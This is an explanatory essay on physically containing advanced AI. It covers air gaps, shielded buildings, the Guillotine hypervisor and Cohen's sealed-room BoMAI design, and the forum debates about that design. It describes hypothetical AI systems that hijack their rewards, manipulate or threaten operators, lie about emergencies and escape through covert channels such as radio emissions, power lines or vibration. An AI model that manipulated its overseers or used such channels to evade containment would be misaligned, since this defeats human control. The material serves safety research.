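# Requiring Advanced AI to Run in Physical Containment: What the Rules Would Demand, Cost and Achieve

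## What does it mean to contain an AI physically?

Containment means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have chosen. Researchers also call this boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the three terms interchangeably. Physical containment adds walls, distance and shielding to any software restrictions, and limits the system's physical connections to the outside.

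Companies usually keep an AI model in a data center, where customers send it requests over the internet. The model may also have permission to search the web, query databases or run programs. Each of those permissions opens a channel between the model and the outside world, and the text it sends back to customers is another. To contain the system, the company would have to list these channels, close the ones it doesn't want and monitor the rest.

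The case for containing an AI starts with testing. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI about as able as a person at most mental work), trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number the game's memory can hold. An AGI might find those bugs too, then find more in the program that imitates the game console, and end up running code on the underlying server. It could do all this just to raise its score, without anyone having given it a hostile goal. Its developers would want to discover this behavior in a test, but the test itself is unsafe if the system can break out of the test environment.

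For this reason, Babcock and colleagues say a container should do more than keep the AI in. It should block unintended inputs and outputs, protect the log files so that developers can see what the AI computed, and run checks that the AI cannot switch off. Developers should also be able to repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and prevent experiments on the same hardware from passing information to each other. Much of this is meant to make test results trustworthy, which physical walls do little to ensure.

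### Four degrees of isolation

**A sandbox on a connected machine.** A sandbox is a software environment meant to limit what a program can reach, often on a machine that is online. In one common type, the process gives up its access to most files and system functions before any risky code runs, and the operating system refuses later requests for them. A virtual machine goes further and runs a second operating system inside the first, which limits the inner system's control of the hardware.

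Anything the operators permit can cross this boundary, and so can anything that exploits a flaw in the software. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. Those flaws are now old, but the rate at which new ones appeared worried the researchers because it suggested that many more remained. They were also uneasy about graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, because the software that drives them is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware.

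An **air-gapped machine** has no network connection to other computers. A large model needs more than one machine, so the whole cluster has to be air-gapped. The 2017 guidelines describe machines in a single data center, wired to each other but not to the internet.

Disconnecting the computer from outside networks removes the AI's easiest way out. But people still carry questions and data in and answers out, and a storage drive can move data across the gap just as a cable can. Developers may also create a connection by accident, and Babcock and colleagues expect some to do so while working around a technical problem. Computers also emit weak radio signals as they work, and a program could adjust its computation to send a message in them. It might also send one by varying the machine's power consumption. Such a message needs a receiver, so the leak matters most where a person or device is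 listening nearby.

**An air-gapped machine in a shielded building.** Shielding blocks the radio signals. The technology existed when Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016, though mainly in military use. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper about AIs that only answer questions, describes an extreme version in which the machine sits inside a Faraday cage (an enclosure of conducting material that blocks radio waves). The cage might be filled with inert gas, and it is surrounded by explosives that a human gatekeeper can set off and buried in a concrete bunker. The paper favors crude barriers over clever ones because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but has no limbs to break down a wall.

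Information can still get through physical containment. The building needs electricity, so the power line remains a possible channel unless engineers filter it. Staff come and go, and they can take information with them in the things they carry or in their memory of what they read on the screen.

One form of physical containment is a sealed room that also holds the operator, the person who gives the AI tasks, reads its output and, in some designs, rewards it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such a room. The AI's text appears on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information is supposed to leave while it is shut. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode (the current session of work) before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn a reward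 of zero. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), on the same agent, keeps this arrangement.

If the room works as designed, nothing enters or leaves during an episode. Afterwards, the operator leaves and can tell anyone what the AI wrote. The sealed room therefore delays the AI's influence on the world but doesn't prevent it, and the delay is useful only if the AI's objective doesn't extend beyond the current episode.

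Not every design stays at one degree. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose a hypervisor (the layer of software that supervises virtual machines) with six levels of isolation, which administrators can change while the model is in service:

- At the "standard" level the model exchanges data with the outside through monitored ports.
- "Probation" restricts those ports or adds logging.
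- "Severed" closes them but leaves the processors on, so that people can inspect the model's memory.
- "Offline" cuts the power and physically disconnects the cables.
- "Decapitation" damages the cables, so that someone must replace them before the model can run again.
- "Immolation" destroys the installation by fire, flooding or other means.

In ordinary service, a Guillotine model runs in an unusually strong sandbox on a connected machine. It has its own processor cores so that it cannot spy on its supervisor through shared hardware. Much of the physical apparatus is for emergencies, and the model has already stopped running before anyone disconnects the cables. Any three of seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to relax it.

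### Why the operator matters

Suppose a water company asks an air-gapped AI to write control software for its pumps. An engineer reads the program, finds it convincing, copies it onto a drive and installs it. The AI has now acted on the pumps, even though the air gap stayed intact. Any flaw the engineer could not spot is now in the software that runs the pumps.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that the central weakness of boxing is social engineering. Even if the physical box is well built, the AI can escape by persuading or tricking the people who talk to it, or by giving them technology with a hidden defect. They may also come to depend on its answers so heavily that they no longer dare to switch it off.

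The usual evidence that an AI could talk its way out of containment is a set of role-playing games by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He played a boxed AI, and other people played gatekeepers who would each earn $10 by keeping him in. He persuaded three of five to let him out using only argument. Babcock and colleagues report that others later repeated the result. Five informal games with such small stakes are not enough to estimate how often trained staff would give way. But they show that a person who has promised to keep the box shut may open it after a conversation, and that the party inside need not be superhuman to persuade them.

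One response is to let the AI answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Manipulation then takes much longer, but the AI could still pass a message over a long series of questions, and the answers themselves can influence people. The restriction also makes the AI far less useful. Babcock and colleagues suggest stricter limits for more intelligent AIs. Past some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an AI they do not trust, and at a higher level even reading its log files would require great care. Because only a few people need to deal with the AI directly, a developer can also screen and train them, though they would still face whatever trickery it is capable of.

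### Containment, weight security and alignment

People discussing AI safety often confuse containment with two other kinds of protection, weight security and alignment. Weight security protects a model's parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) from theft by outsiders, whereas containment stops the AI itself from getting out. Alignment means making the AI's aims acceptable, so that it would do no harm even if nothing restrained it.

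The overlap in vocabulary causes confusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores AI companies' safety policies, quotes a description of containment measures as "largely information security measures" that control who has access to a model. The same passage adds that, when the risk is loss of control, containment also covers confining an AI that acts on its own. A company can therefore report "containment measures" that consist almost entirely of protections against theft.

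A hypothetical model for chemistry research shows how far the three can come apart.

- *Containment alone.* The model runs on an air-gapped machine in a shielded building, and staff pass only approved questions in and approved answers out. Its aims are bad. The developer keeps a spare copy of the weights on a drive in an unlocked office, where a visitor could pocket it.
- *Weight security alone.* The developer encrypts the weights and guards them so well that no one can copy them. The model, with the same bad aims, has an email account, a budget and free use of the internet.
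- *Alignment alone.* The developer has succeeded in giving the model good aims, then posts the weights online for anyone to download and connect to whatever they like.

Still, the protections depend on each other. A thief who takes the drive from the unlocked office can run the model anywhere, and the shielded building then contains only one copy of it. Mickens and colleagues make the same distinction between the two kinds of security. They describe earlier work by Nevo and colleagues, which sets out five security levels for protecting weights. From level two upwards, for example, the weights may be kept only on servers, never on personal devices. Mickens and colleagues note that this work concentrates on theft and not on the wider problem of containing a malicious AI.

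### From confined programs to boxed AI

The technical problem of containment is older than the worry about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program does not leak the data to the program's owner. He described three kinds of leak. The program can write to storage that the owner later reads. It can misuse a legitimate channel such as the bill for its services, where the amount charged can encode a few bits of data. Or it can use what Lampson called a covert channel, which was never intended for communication. For example, a program can vary how hard it works the machine to signal to another program that measures the slowdown. Such a channel may be very slow, but a suitable code will get the message through as long as the effect is not zero.

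Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He judged this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that the customer either dictate what goes into the bill and how the program loads the machine, or accept a small, bounded leak. All of these are software measures. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and the same doubt applies to buildings.

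In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered the oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. Here the threat is the program itself rather than a dishonest owner. This line of work calls for both physical and software measures. Alongside the cage and the bunker, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists resetting the AI after each run and placing it in nested virtual machines. The paper suggests that people probably already know how to restrict an AI's capabilities, and that further research would gain more by working on the AI's motives.

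In 2016, Babcock and colleagues found no available software that met all their requirements for a container. They mostly recommended more and better software, arranged in layers so that a flaw in one would not free the AI. Their 2017 guidelines list physical isolation as one category of tool alongside safe programming languages, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines and software emulation of a processor. They also classify containment as light, medium or heavy according to the burden on developers. A data center in a very inaccessible place counts as heavy, and they expected researchers in a competitive field to refuse anything like it. They saw containment as a temporary tool for testing AIs until developers could make ones that need no container.

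The two views can be reconciled. A thick wall is well-understood technology, as the oracle papers say. Babcock and colleagues were considering a working laboratory, where people need to get data in, read results and fix faults, and most of the difficulties they raise come from those needs.

More recent designs combine the approaches. Cohen and colleagues run their agent on a mathematically proven operating system and put the machine in the sealed room. Mickens and colleagues add special processors, kill switches and a law requiring containment, since a container protects nobody if developers can choose not to use it.

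### Who would have to contain what, and when?

A containment rule would legally require that certain AI systems be trained, tested or used only in physical containment. It would have to specify whom it binds. The developer is the obvious candidate, but another company may own the data center, and customers may run their own copies of the system. The rule would also need a test for which systems are dangerous enough to require containment. Mickens and colleagues would borrow one from the European Union's AI Act, which has a category for models that pose systemic risk, with criteria such as a model's size, training data and autonomy.

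Choosing the stage at which to contain an AI is harder, because the designs were built for different stages. The agent in the sealed room learns from one episode to the next, so it is trained and used in the same place. Babcock and colleagues had laboratory testing in mind, where it is at least possible to disconnect the AI from the internet. Guillotine is for models that have been trained and deployed, and it is designed to use a network in ordinary operation.

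None of these papers separately discusses internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Internal deployment is hard to reconcile with physical containment. If hundreds of employees read a model's output and run the code it writes, all of them are operators, and the company's own network is outside the boundary. Public use is even harder to reconcile, since millions of customers cannot work inside the facility. For them the realistic options are a sandbox, perhaps with a kill switch, or no access to that model. A rule that began only at public release would be easier to write, but it would not cover early tests, when developers know least about the model.

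## Why would the operator be sealed in with the machine?

Most containment designs put the AI inside the box and the operator outside it, so the AI can influence the world through the operator while it is still running and collecting rewards. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by sealing the operator in with the AI. They call their agent Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. "Myopic" means that the agent ignores everything after the current episode, and the room is of little use without this property.

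BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, a program that picks its actions to earn as much reward as it can. For simple tasks, another program could score its answers. But nobody knows how to write a program that scores a research proposal or a philosophical argument, so a person, the operator, has to read and score those answers. The operator makes more kinds of task possible but, as Cohen and colleagues explicitly state, is not a safety measure. Having an operator also creates a risk, which the sealed room addresses.

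That risk is known as reward hijacking. Instead of doing its task, a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner could get more reward by taking control of whatever sets its reward, giving itself the maximum, and stopping people from interfering for as long as it runs. Cohen and colleagues regard this as the correct behavior for a reward maximizer, so they think designers should expect it. An AI that earns points for good medical research, for example, might do best by persuading its operator to run a program that seizes the scoring system. The sealed room is meant to make such a plan worthless to the agent, even if the agent knows how to carry it out.

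### What happens in an episode

Each episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. At every step, the operator answers BoMAI's text with a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator leaves early, all the remaining rewards are zero. The next episode begins only when an operator comes in and starts it, which locks the door again.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the expected total reward of the current episode:

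V = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ]

Here m is the number of steps in the episode, r₁ is the reward at the first step, and so on. E is the expected value, an average over possible outcomes weighted by the probabilities BoMAI assigns them. In this design, "myopic" means only that the sum stops at the end of the episode. BoMAI learns from earlier episodes but gives no weight to rewards in later ones when it plans.

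In some episodes a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses the actions in BoMAI's place. This happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor, and the probability falls towards zero as there is less left to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In a 2019 forum discussion, Cohen said he didn't let the agent explore by itself because a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether that earned more reward.

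### Why outside influence doesn't pay

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, with at most 1 point of reward per step, and BoMAI can earn 80 points by giving good answers. It could instead persuade the operator to leave at step 60 and run code that would give BoMAI control of its own rewards in every later episode. But leaving would end the episode, so BoMAI would get nothing for the last 40 steps and could earn at most 60 points. Even if the code worked perfectly, it would start running too late to add to that total. BoMAI therefore keeps giving good answers, which earn it more in the current episode.

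Now give the same choice to an agent that also counts the next 50 episodes.

| | This episode | Next 50 episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give good answers | 80 | 50 × 80 = 4,000 | 4,080 |
| Get the operator to leave at step 60 | 60 | 50 × 100 = 5,000 | 5,060 |

This agent prefers to influence the outside world, even though the room and the door are the same. It would still prefer this if it counted only two later episodes instead of 50, because outside influence would score 260 points and the other plan 240. If it counted only one, the two plans would tie at 160.

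The plan doesn't have to be reliable either. Suppose that if the attempt fails, the agent loses only the rest of the current episode and then goes back to earning 80. With 50 later episodes at stake, the attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 2 percent.

The room changes the agent's incentives only if the agent is myopic, meaning that it cares only about the current episode. In BoMAI, myopia is part of the algorithm, and anyone can check it by reading the formula. Training a neural network with a reward for each episode may or may not produce a myopic agent, and the developer has no such formula to inspect. The developer's case for safety then depends on assuming myopia, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

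Even a truly myopic agent has no incentive to protect the outside world. Once BoMAI has received its last reward, its objective doesn't depend on whether the operator's next actions are useful or disastrous.

### What the theorem proves

The arithmetic above assumes that BoMAI knows how the room works, but BoMAI has to learn this by comparing world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to replies and rewards. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model given everything it has seen and plans with it.

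Cohen and colleagues noticed a gap here. When the operator types a reward, the computer stores it in memory. The reward might be the number the operator typed in one world-model and whatever number the memory holds in another. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the past equally well. But an agent using the memory model has a reason to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that changes the stored number. The closed door doesn't prevent this, because a change made after the episode would still count as changing the reward.

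Their remedy is to penalize world-models for the memory they need to predict what happens during an episode. A model of the room alone can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. A model in which the agent's actions affect the outside world and come back as reward also has to compute those outside events before it can predict the reward, which should take more memory. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's starting probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra units divide the starting probability by about a thousand.

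Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their Eventual Benignity Theorem is about which models BoMAI ends up using. As the designers make the memory penalty more severe, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model. The proof takes for granted that nobody has tampered with the computer, and it rests on two assumptions about world-models:

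- *Prior support.* BoMAI starts with some probability, however small, on the true description of its environment and on the true description of how its mentor behaves.
- *Space requirements.* Any world-model that predicts accurately enough but is not benign needs more memory than the true one.

Prior support ensures that inaccurate models are eventually rejected as evidence comes in. Under the space assumption, every accurate but non-benign model uses more memory than the true model, so a severe enough penalty on memory use will probably eliminate the non-benign ones.

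It is hard to say whether the space assumption is true. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on a public leaderboard for small control problems, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk. For each of ten problems, they took the smallest neural network that performed better than the median entry and used the width of its widest layer as a rough measure of memory. Larger problems generally went with larger networks. A problem described by two numbers needed a layer 20 units wide, while two problems described by 24 numbers needed layers 400 and 1,600 units wide. The difference between those last two shows that memory use depends on more than the size of the problem, and all ten problems are tiny compared with a room containing a person. Cohen and colleagues present the exercise as a sign that researchers can test the assumption and do not claim to have settled it.

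The theorem also has limits even if both assumptions are true. It is asymptotic, so it describes what happens eventually but not when. In the forum discussion of an earlier version of the proof, a commenter pointed out to Cohen that such a result allows any finite number of harmful episodes first, even one of which might be disastrous. Cohen and colleagues reply informally that they expect the agent to learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, because mentors can demonstrate this repeatedly. They expect it to take much longer to understand the outside world well enough to make dangerous plans there. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they have not proved it.

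The algorithm also requires more computation than any computer could perform. To satisfy the prior support assumption, BoMAI has to consider models as detailed as the whole world. It also searches every possible sequence of actions. Even with two actions per step, a 100-step episode has about 10³⁰ sequences. Any real system would have to use shortcuts, and Cohen agreed in the forum discussion that researchers would need to check whether each shortcut breaks the guarantee. He was most worried that an approximate search might create processes inside the agent that have their own goals.

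### Manipulation inside the room

Before publication, Cohen posted the design for criticism on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, and offered small cash prizes for the best comments. Cohen and colleagues replaced much of the mathematics that commenters had attacked before presenting the design at the AAAI conference in 2020. But the objections about the operator apply equally to the draft and the published version.

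In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), one commenter argued that a powerful BoMAI would manipulate its operator. In the example above, good answers earn 80 points and leaving early earns at most 60. But if BoMAI can persuade the operator to give full marks for every step, it earns 100 without anyone leaving the room. Myopia doesn't discourage this, because all the reward falls within the episode. The commenter concluded that the setup would never solve a problem harder than manipulating a person.

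Cohen replied that he expected manipulation to be quite hard compared with other tasks, and that if he was wrong, the mistake would not be catastrophic and the developers could change the setup and try again. They could, for instance, add a monitor who watches the operator and sets the whole episode's reward to zero if anything looks suspicious. In the example, manipulation would then earn 100 points only if the monitor missed it, so good answers would score higher on average as long as the monitor caught more than one attempt in five.

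The monitor also creates a problem. While the operator is easy to manipulate, the agent has no reason to attempt anything harder. If the developers make both people in the room very hard to fool, other routes to 100 points become more attractive, including finding a flaw in the room. Cohen accepted in the discussion that the setup would be unsafe if the room were not secure. In his view, the setup is safe because the agent has nothing to gain outside, which is true only while the room remains secure.

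Cohen and colleagues discuss a nastier form of manipulation, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. It would have no reason to call off the threat after getting its way, since it doesn't care what happens outside. They answer that BoMAI can act on the world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. This works against an open threat, but it is less reassuring if the operator has already agreed to do something that seems harmless, because the operator could, as they acknowledge, serve BoMAI without knowing it.

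Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, was less optimistic than Cohen about the operator. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that some form of manipulation would be BoMAI's best way to earn reward, if the episode allowed enough exchanges and long enough answers. Both men were guessing about an AI that nobody has built, and Yudkowsky's role-playing games are too few and too informal to show which of them is right. A developer who planned a sealed room would have to test the operator's resistance to manipulation rather than assume it.

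### What the operator takes home

The discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* also covered what could happen after the operator leaves the room. Wei Dai, who won $40 of Cohen's prize money for pointing out "a plausible dangerous side-effect", imagined that BoMAI might win high rewards by giving the operator a new view of the world. The view might imply that people should be very generous to the AI, or it might come as a series of answers that feel deeply insightful. The operator would then want to share it with others. An idea that persuades a skeptical operator might also persuade other people, even though BoMAI did not design it to spread.

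Cohen answered that surprising outcomes are likely when something is working to bring them about, and unlikely otherwise. BoMAI works to please the operator and gains nothing from what happens later. The operator might leave devoted to the AI, but most people with an unusual motive could not take over the world or cause an extinction. He compared the worry to the fear that the first nuclear reactions might set the atmosphere on fire. He thought people were right to check, because the temperatures were unprecedented, and that an operator who had spent a day with a superhuman AI might also be in an unprecedented state of mind.

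Wei Dai worried less about a single operator seizing power than about bad but very persuasive ideas that would permanently limit what humanity could achieve. He also doubted that trial and error was safe. If developers responded to each case of manipulation by blocking that method and running the AI again, they would give it many chances to find a method with terrible side effects. Abandoning the design after the first case would be less risky. Cohen was not convinced, and the two did not settle the point.

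Cohen's argument is strong against any particular disaster, because nothing in the agent's objective favors it, but weaker against side effects in general. Wei Dai suggested reducing the risk by limiting the number and length of BoMAI's answers. That would give the AI less opportunity to persuade, but would also make it harder for it to explain anything complicated.

### Answers that only look good

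Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who co-invented AI safety via debate, raised an objection that would apply even if BoMAI never manipulated anyone in an alarming way. The operator gives the reward before leaving and so can judge only how good an answer looks. BoMAI therefore learns to produce answers that look good to a person but may not be good. Christiano added that anyone who relied on such a system would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

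The timing of the rewards makes this worse. Another commenter imagined asking the AI whether to develop wind energy. The advice might look excellent in the room but turn out, years after the episode ended, to have harmed birds and let pests multiply. Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the rule that makes outside influence worthless to BoMAI also gives it a reason to lie and say no, because an operator who leaves for hospital ends the episode and its rewards.

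Cohen conceded that BoMAI could do only tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room, but he thought such an AI could still be very useful over many episodes. A cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, test it in a laboratory, and come back better informed if it failed. Cohen and colleagues add that researchers could start a new episode and ask for the best argument that the next proposal will fail. Each round would make the researchers better judges. Cohen and colleagues consider these experiments safe because they believe deception by an unambitious agent is not a dangerous kind of failure.

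The procedure might be very slow. BoMAI also has a reason to make its criticism sound good rather than be correct, so the researchers would need another episode to criticize the criticism, and so on. Wei Dai pointed out that they would be searching an exponentially growing tree of arguments by hand. If every argument had ten possible objections, there would be a thousand to examine at the third level. Cohen agreed that this was a problem.

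Cohen also described an older idea of his, which would tie the reward to facts. BoMAI answers a question, and before leaving, the operator has to predict something about the outside world, such as whether a certain chemical will suppress a certain protein. Staff later check the prediction and turn its score into BoMAI's reward. An answer that only looked good would not help the operator predict correctly. But the reward would then depend on something people measure after the door has opened, which the sealed room was supposed to avoid. Cohen wanted to get around this by having BoMAI treat the facts as independent of its answer. He said he had not thought about the scheme for some time and was not confident it would work.

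### Sealing in the judge of a debate

Christiano had already helped to develop a different way of handling answers that a person cannot judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AIs to argue against each other. The AIs take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. An operator who could not find a proposal's flaw unaided might recognize it when the opposing AI points it out.

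During the 2019 discussion, Wei Dai asked whether debate would be benign in Cohen's sense. Cohen said no, because either debater could gain by getting the judge to build another AI, which would take over, replace the judge and declare that debater the winner. Wei Dai suggested putting the debaters and the judge in a sealed room together, an idea Cohen took up a year later.

Cohen (2020), in *The “AI Debate” Debate*, argued for putting the human moderator inside a box and ending the debate as soon as the moderator leaves. A debater would then gain nothing by tricking the moderator into going out to run some code, because the debate would be over before the code could run. He called the classic AI box "a box with a giant hole in it", since the AI's words reach someone in the outside world. With the moderator inside, he thought, developers could safely try different rules to find out how to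 run a good debate.

One replier gave two reasons for concern. He wrote that research at this stage should map out the plausible approaches to alignment, for which viability matters as much as safety. He also doubted that debate could be made safe without being competitive. Debate uses trustworthy AIs to guide the training of new ones, and if the trustworthy AIs are less capable than the one in training, he expected the new AI to eventually become hostile. He thought keeping every misaligned component out of a system would be much harder than ensuring that such components gain no advantage inside it.

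Cohen saw no reason why two AIs that are well matched with each other should also have to match those of rival projects. He also didn't trust an even match to keep people safe. He compared the debaters to two equally good basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite ends, where scoring first means taking over the world. Their shots may collide above the rim for a while, but one will probably go in eventually.

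Much of this disagreement is about which research is worth doing. The replier worried that a debate method that needs a sealed room may not be worth developing, though he did not dispute that the room would remove the reason to send the judge outside. Cohen was looking for a setup in which a failed debate does no lasting harm.

The room would not stop the debaters from manipulating the judge during the debate. Wei Dai described a debater who is about to lose and warns the judge that the other side is attempting mind control and that reading another word from it would be dangerous. The judge cannot check the warning without taking that risk. Cohen suggested that the judge should stop reading and give the side that raised the alarm a 25 percent chance of winning. Wei Dai noted that a debater who really was attempting mind control would then still win 75 percent of the time after being caught.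 Cohen was left hoping that exposing a deception is easier than carrying one out, and neither of them knew how to test this without putting a person in front of a superhuman AI.

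## What would the sealed room have to block, and could it hold?

The room must be secure for BoMAI to have nothing to gain outside it. Cohen and colleagues describe how to build such a room in an appendix to their 2019 paper. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* pointed out that the standard is strict because the designers have to assume the AI has already won over the operator. The room must therefore stop an operator who is trying to send a message out with help from an AI that may be more intelligent than anyone outside.

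### The room from the inside out

The design has five layers:

1. A glass box holds the operator, who has nothing but a body and some clothes to work with.
2. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass.
3. A concrete box surrounds the near-vacuum. The computer sits in the inner wall of this box, so the operator can read the screen through the glass but cannot take the machine apart.
4. A second near-vacuum surrounds the concrete.
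5. A second concrete box encloses everything, with a Faraday cage around it.

Airtight doors lead through the layers. The glass has to be strong because it has air on one side and almost none on the other, which puts a force of about ten tonnes on each square meter.

The operator types replies and rewards without a keyboard, by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass box from the concrete wall. In the forum discussion, Cohen imagined a few dozen beams in a row, with the operator blocking two at once for each key. Blocking a separate beam ends the episode, disarms the explosives, lets air into both vacuums and unlocks the doors.

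The explosives are there in case a seal fails. Sensors monitor the pressure in both vacuums, and if it rises in either one, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's, but they give no failure rate for the sensors. Real seals let in a little air, so engineers would have to set the alarm threshold high enough to ignore ordinary seepage and low enough to catch a small hole. A false alarm would kill the operator. It is also unclear whether the law would let an employer offer the job.

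One commenter worried that the room would also need things such as a power supply, cooling and fresh air, and that information could escape through any of these that were outside. Cohen replied that the power supply would go in the inner concrete wall with the computer, and that the operator could have an oxygen tank and perhaps some ice on the floor to keep cool.

Ice might be enough to absorb a person's heat, since a resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts, which would melt about 9 kilograms of ice over an eight-hour episode. A computer using 10 kilowatts would need 80 kilowatt-hours of stored energy for the same episode, about as much as the battery of a large electric car holds, and its heat would melt about 860 kilograms of ice. The heat would also escape slowly, because a wall between two vacuums is insulated like the inside of a vacuum flask. Cohen and colleagues do not explain how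 the wall could hold the cluster of machines that a large model needs.

### Four ways for information to travel

The argument that the room is secure rests on three assumptions about physics:

- Information can cross space only through matter waves (sound and other vibrations), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only a body and clothes.
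- The operator cannot control their own emission of any particles with mass that pass through glass.

The second assumption is that the operator can put only a limited amount of energy into a signal. The third is that nobody can deliberately emit particles such as neutrinos, which the body gives off through natural radioactivity. Given all three assumptions, Cohen and colleagues argue only that designers could keep the number of bits the operator sends during an episode below a limit the designers choose.

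Matter is fairly easy to keep inside the glass box. To push out an object or even a puff of air, the operator would have to make a hole, and the rise in pressure would set off the explosives. A deliberate break would send a very short message, because people outside would notice the blast, but it would also destroy the AI.

That leaves particles already passing through the room. The operator's body blocks a few neutrinos, so the operator could in theory signal to a sufficiently accurate detector outside by moving around. In practice, a person blocks about one neutrino every few years. Muons, which also pass through walls, are a slightly more realistic channel. Cohen and colleagues suggest covering the outer wall with lead, or trusting that nobody will set up muon detectors around the building.

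The concrete blocks visible light, and the Faraday cage blocks other electromagnetic radiation at the relevant frequencies. Research has shown that air-gapped computers can leak signals, so the outer layers have to contain emissions from the computer as well as the operator.

Gravitational waves come from any moving mass, including a person waving an arm, and no wall blocks them. But waves from movements in the room would be far too weak to detect with any known material. A longer detector wouldn't help, because this close to the source, the wave weakens with the detector's length faster than the extra length improves sensitivity. Cohen and colleagues add that nobody would have time to build such a detector before the episode ended. However, an operator from a previous episode could have prepared one in advance, although a myopic AI would have had no reason to ask for it.

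### Why vibration is the hardest

Sound barely travels through a near-vacuum, but unless the whole apparatus is in orbit, at least one solid support for the glass box must cross the vacuum layers. Vibrations can travel along that support, so an operator could tap out a message with a foot. Cohen's first sketch of the room, in the forum discussion, did not mention a support. In the published design, the support is the main difficulty, and Cohen and colleagues call the more exotic channels distractions from it.

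The proposed solution only has to deal with a limited range of frequencies. Very low frequencies are too slow to carry much information before the episode ends, and the operator does not have enough energy to produce very high ones. Between these limits, the part of the support next to the glass box would reduce the vibration, and the part next to the inner concrete box would add strong random vibration across the whole range to mask any remaining signal.

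A standard formula from information theory shows how the two parts work together. In an idealized channel with random noise, the greatest number of bits that can get through each second is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency range in hertz, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Suppose the range is 1,000 hertz wide and the noise is a million times as powerful as what remains of the signal. The operator could then send about 0.0014 bits per second, or 42 bits in an eight-hour episode, which is roughly a five-letter word. If the noise were a billion times as powerful, the total would be about a twenty-fifth of a bit.

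A five-letter word could still matter if someone outside was waiting for it, so the support would have to block vibration very well. Cohen and colleagues suggest using noise cancellation, in which a sensor detects the vibration at one point and a device further along produces the opposite vibration. Because a real support has thickness, the vibration would differ from one side to the other, and the cancellation would be imperfect. They would therefore alternate the cancelling devices with stretches of support long and narrow enough to even out the differences. But the support also has to carry the glass box, which is a reason to make it short and thick. Cohen and colleagues call this an interesting engineering problem and do not claim to have solved it.

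The computer has received less attention than the operator. It sits in the inner concrete box, beyond the first support, so only the second vacuum, which also needs a support, and the outer layers can block its vibrations. Cohen argued in the forum discussion that a computer can move matter only inside itself, that the outer vacuum and the Faraday cage would block any sound or light it made, and that designers could limit how fast it draws power. The appendix concludes only that a room could hide the operator's behavior, so a developer would need an equally careful argument for the computer.

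### Physics that nobody knows yet

The first assumption is meant to list every way information can travel, but the list might be incomplete. Cohen raised this problem himself under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He wrote that if physicists ever discovered another channel, the developers could shut BoMAI down or change the room. Until then, nobody outside would know how to detect the signal.

A commenter answered that a signal doesn't need a listener to have an effect, since an unknown channel might move matter directly or feed into another channel that reaches people. Cohen agreed that his remark had been hasty but still thought it unlikely that other channels existed, and quite unlikely that an isolated person or computer could use one. He was comfortable relying on a proof that escape is physically impossible and didn't regard this as trying to outsmart the AI.

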